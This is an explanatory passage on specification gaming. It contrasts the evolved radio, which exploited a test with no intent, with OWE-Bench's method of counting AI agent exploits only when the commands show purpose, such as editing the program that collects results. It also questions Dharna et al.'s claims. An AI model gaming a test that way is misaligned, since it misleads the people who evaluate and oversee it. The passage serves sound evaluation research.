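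The evolved radio shows that a system can defeat a test without any representation of it, so looking for signs of deliberate cheating will miss some exploits. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for example if they edit the program that collects its results. The receivers could not meet that criterion, because a string of switch settings has no purpose. For the same reason, they are not evidence of how often agents cheat deliberately, or why.

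Dharna and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that a system able to reach its goal by leaving its intended boundaries "will do so". Bird and Layzell had written only that evolution will potentially exploit such opportunities. Both collections consist of anecdotes chosen for being surprising, and the 2018 one includes 32 of 90 submissions, so neither can show how often such exploits occur. For current AI agents, a better source is an audit like OWE-Bench's, in which reviewers read every trial and checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands.
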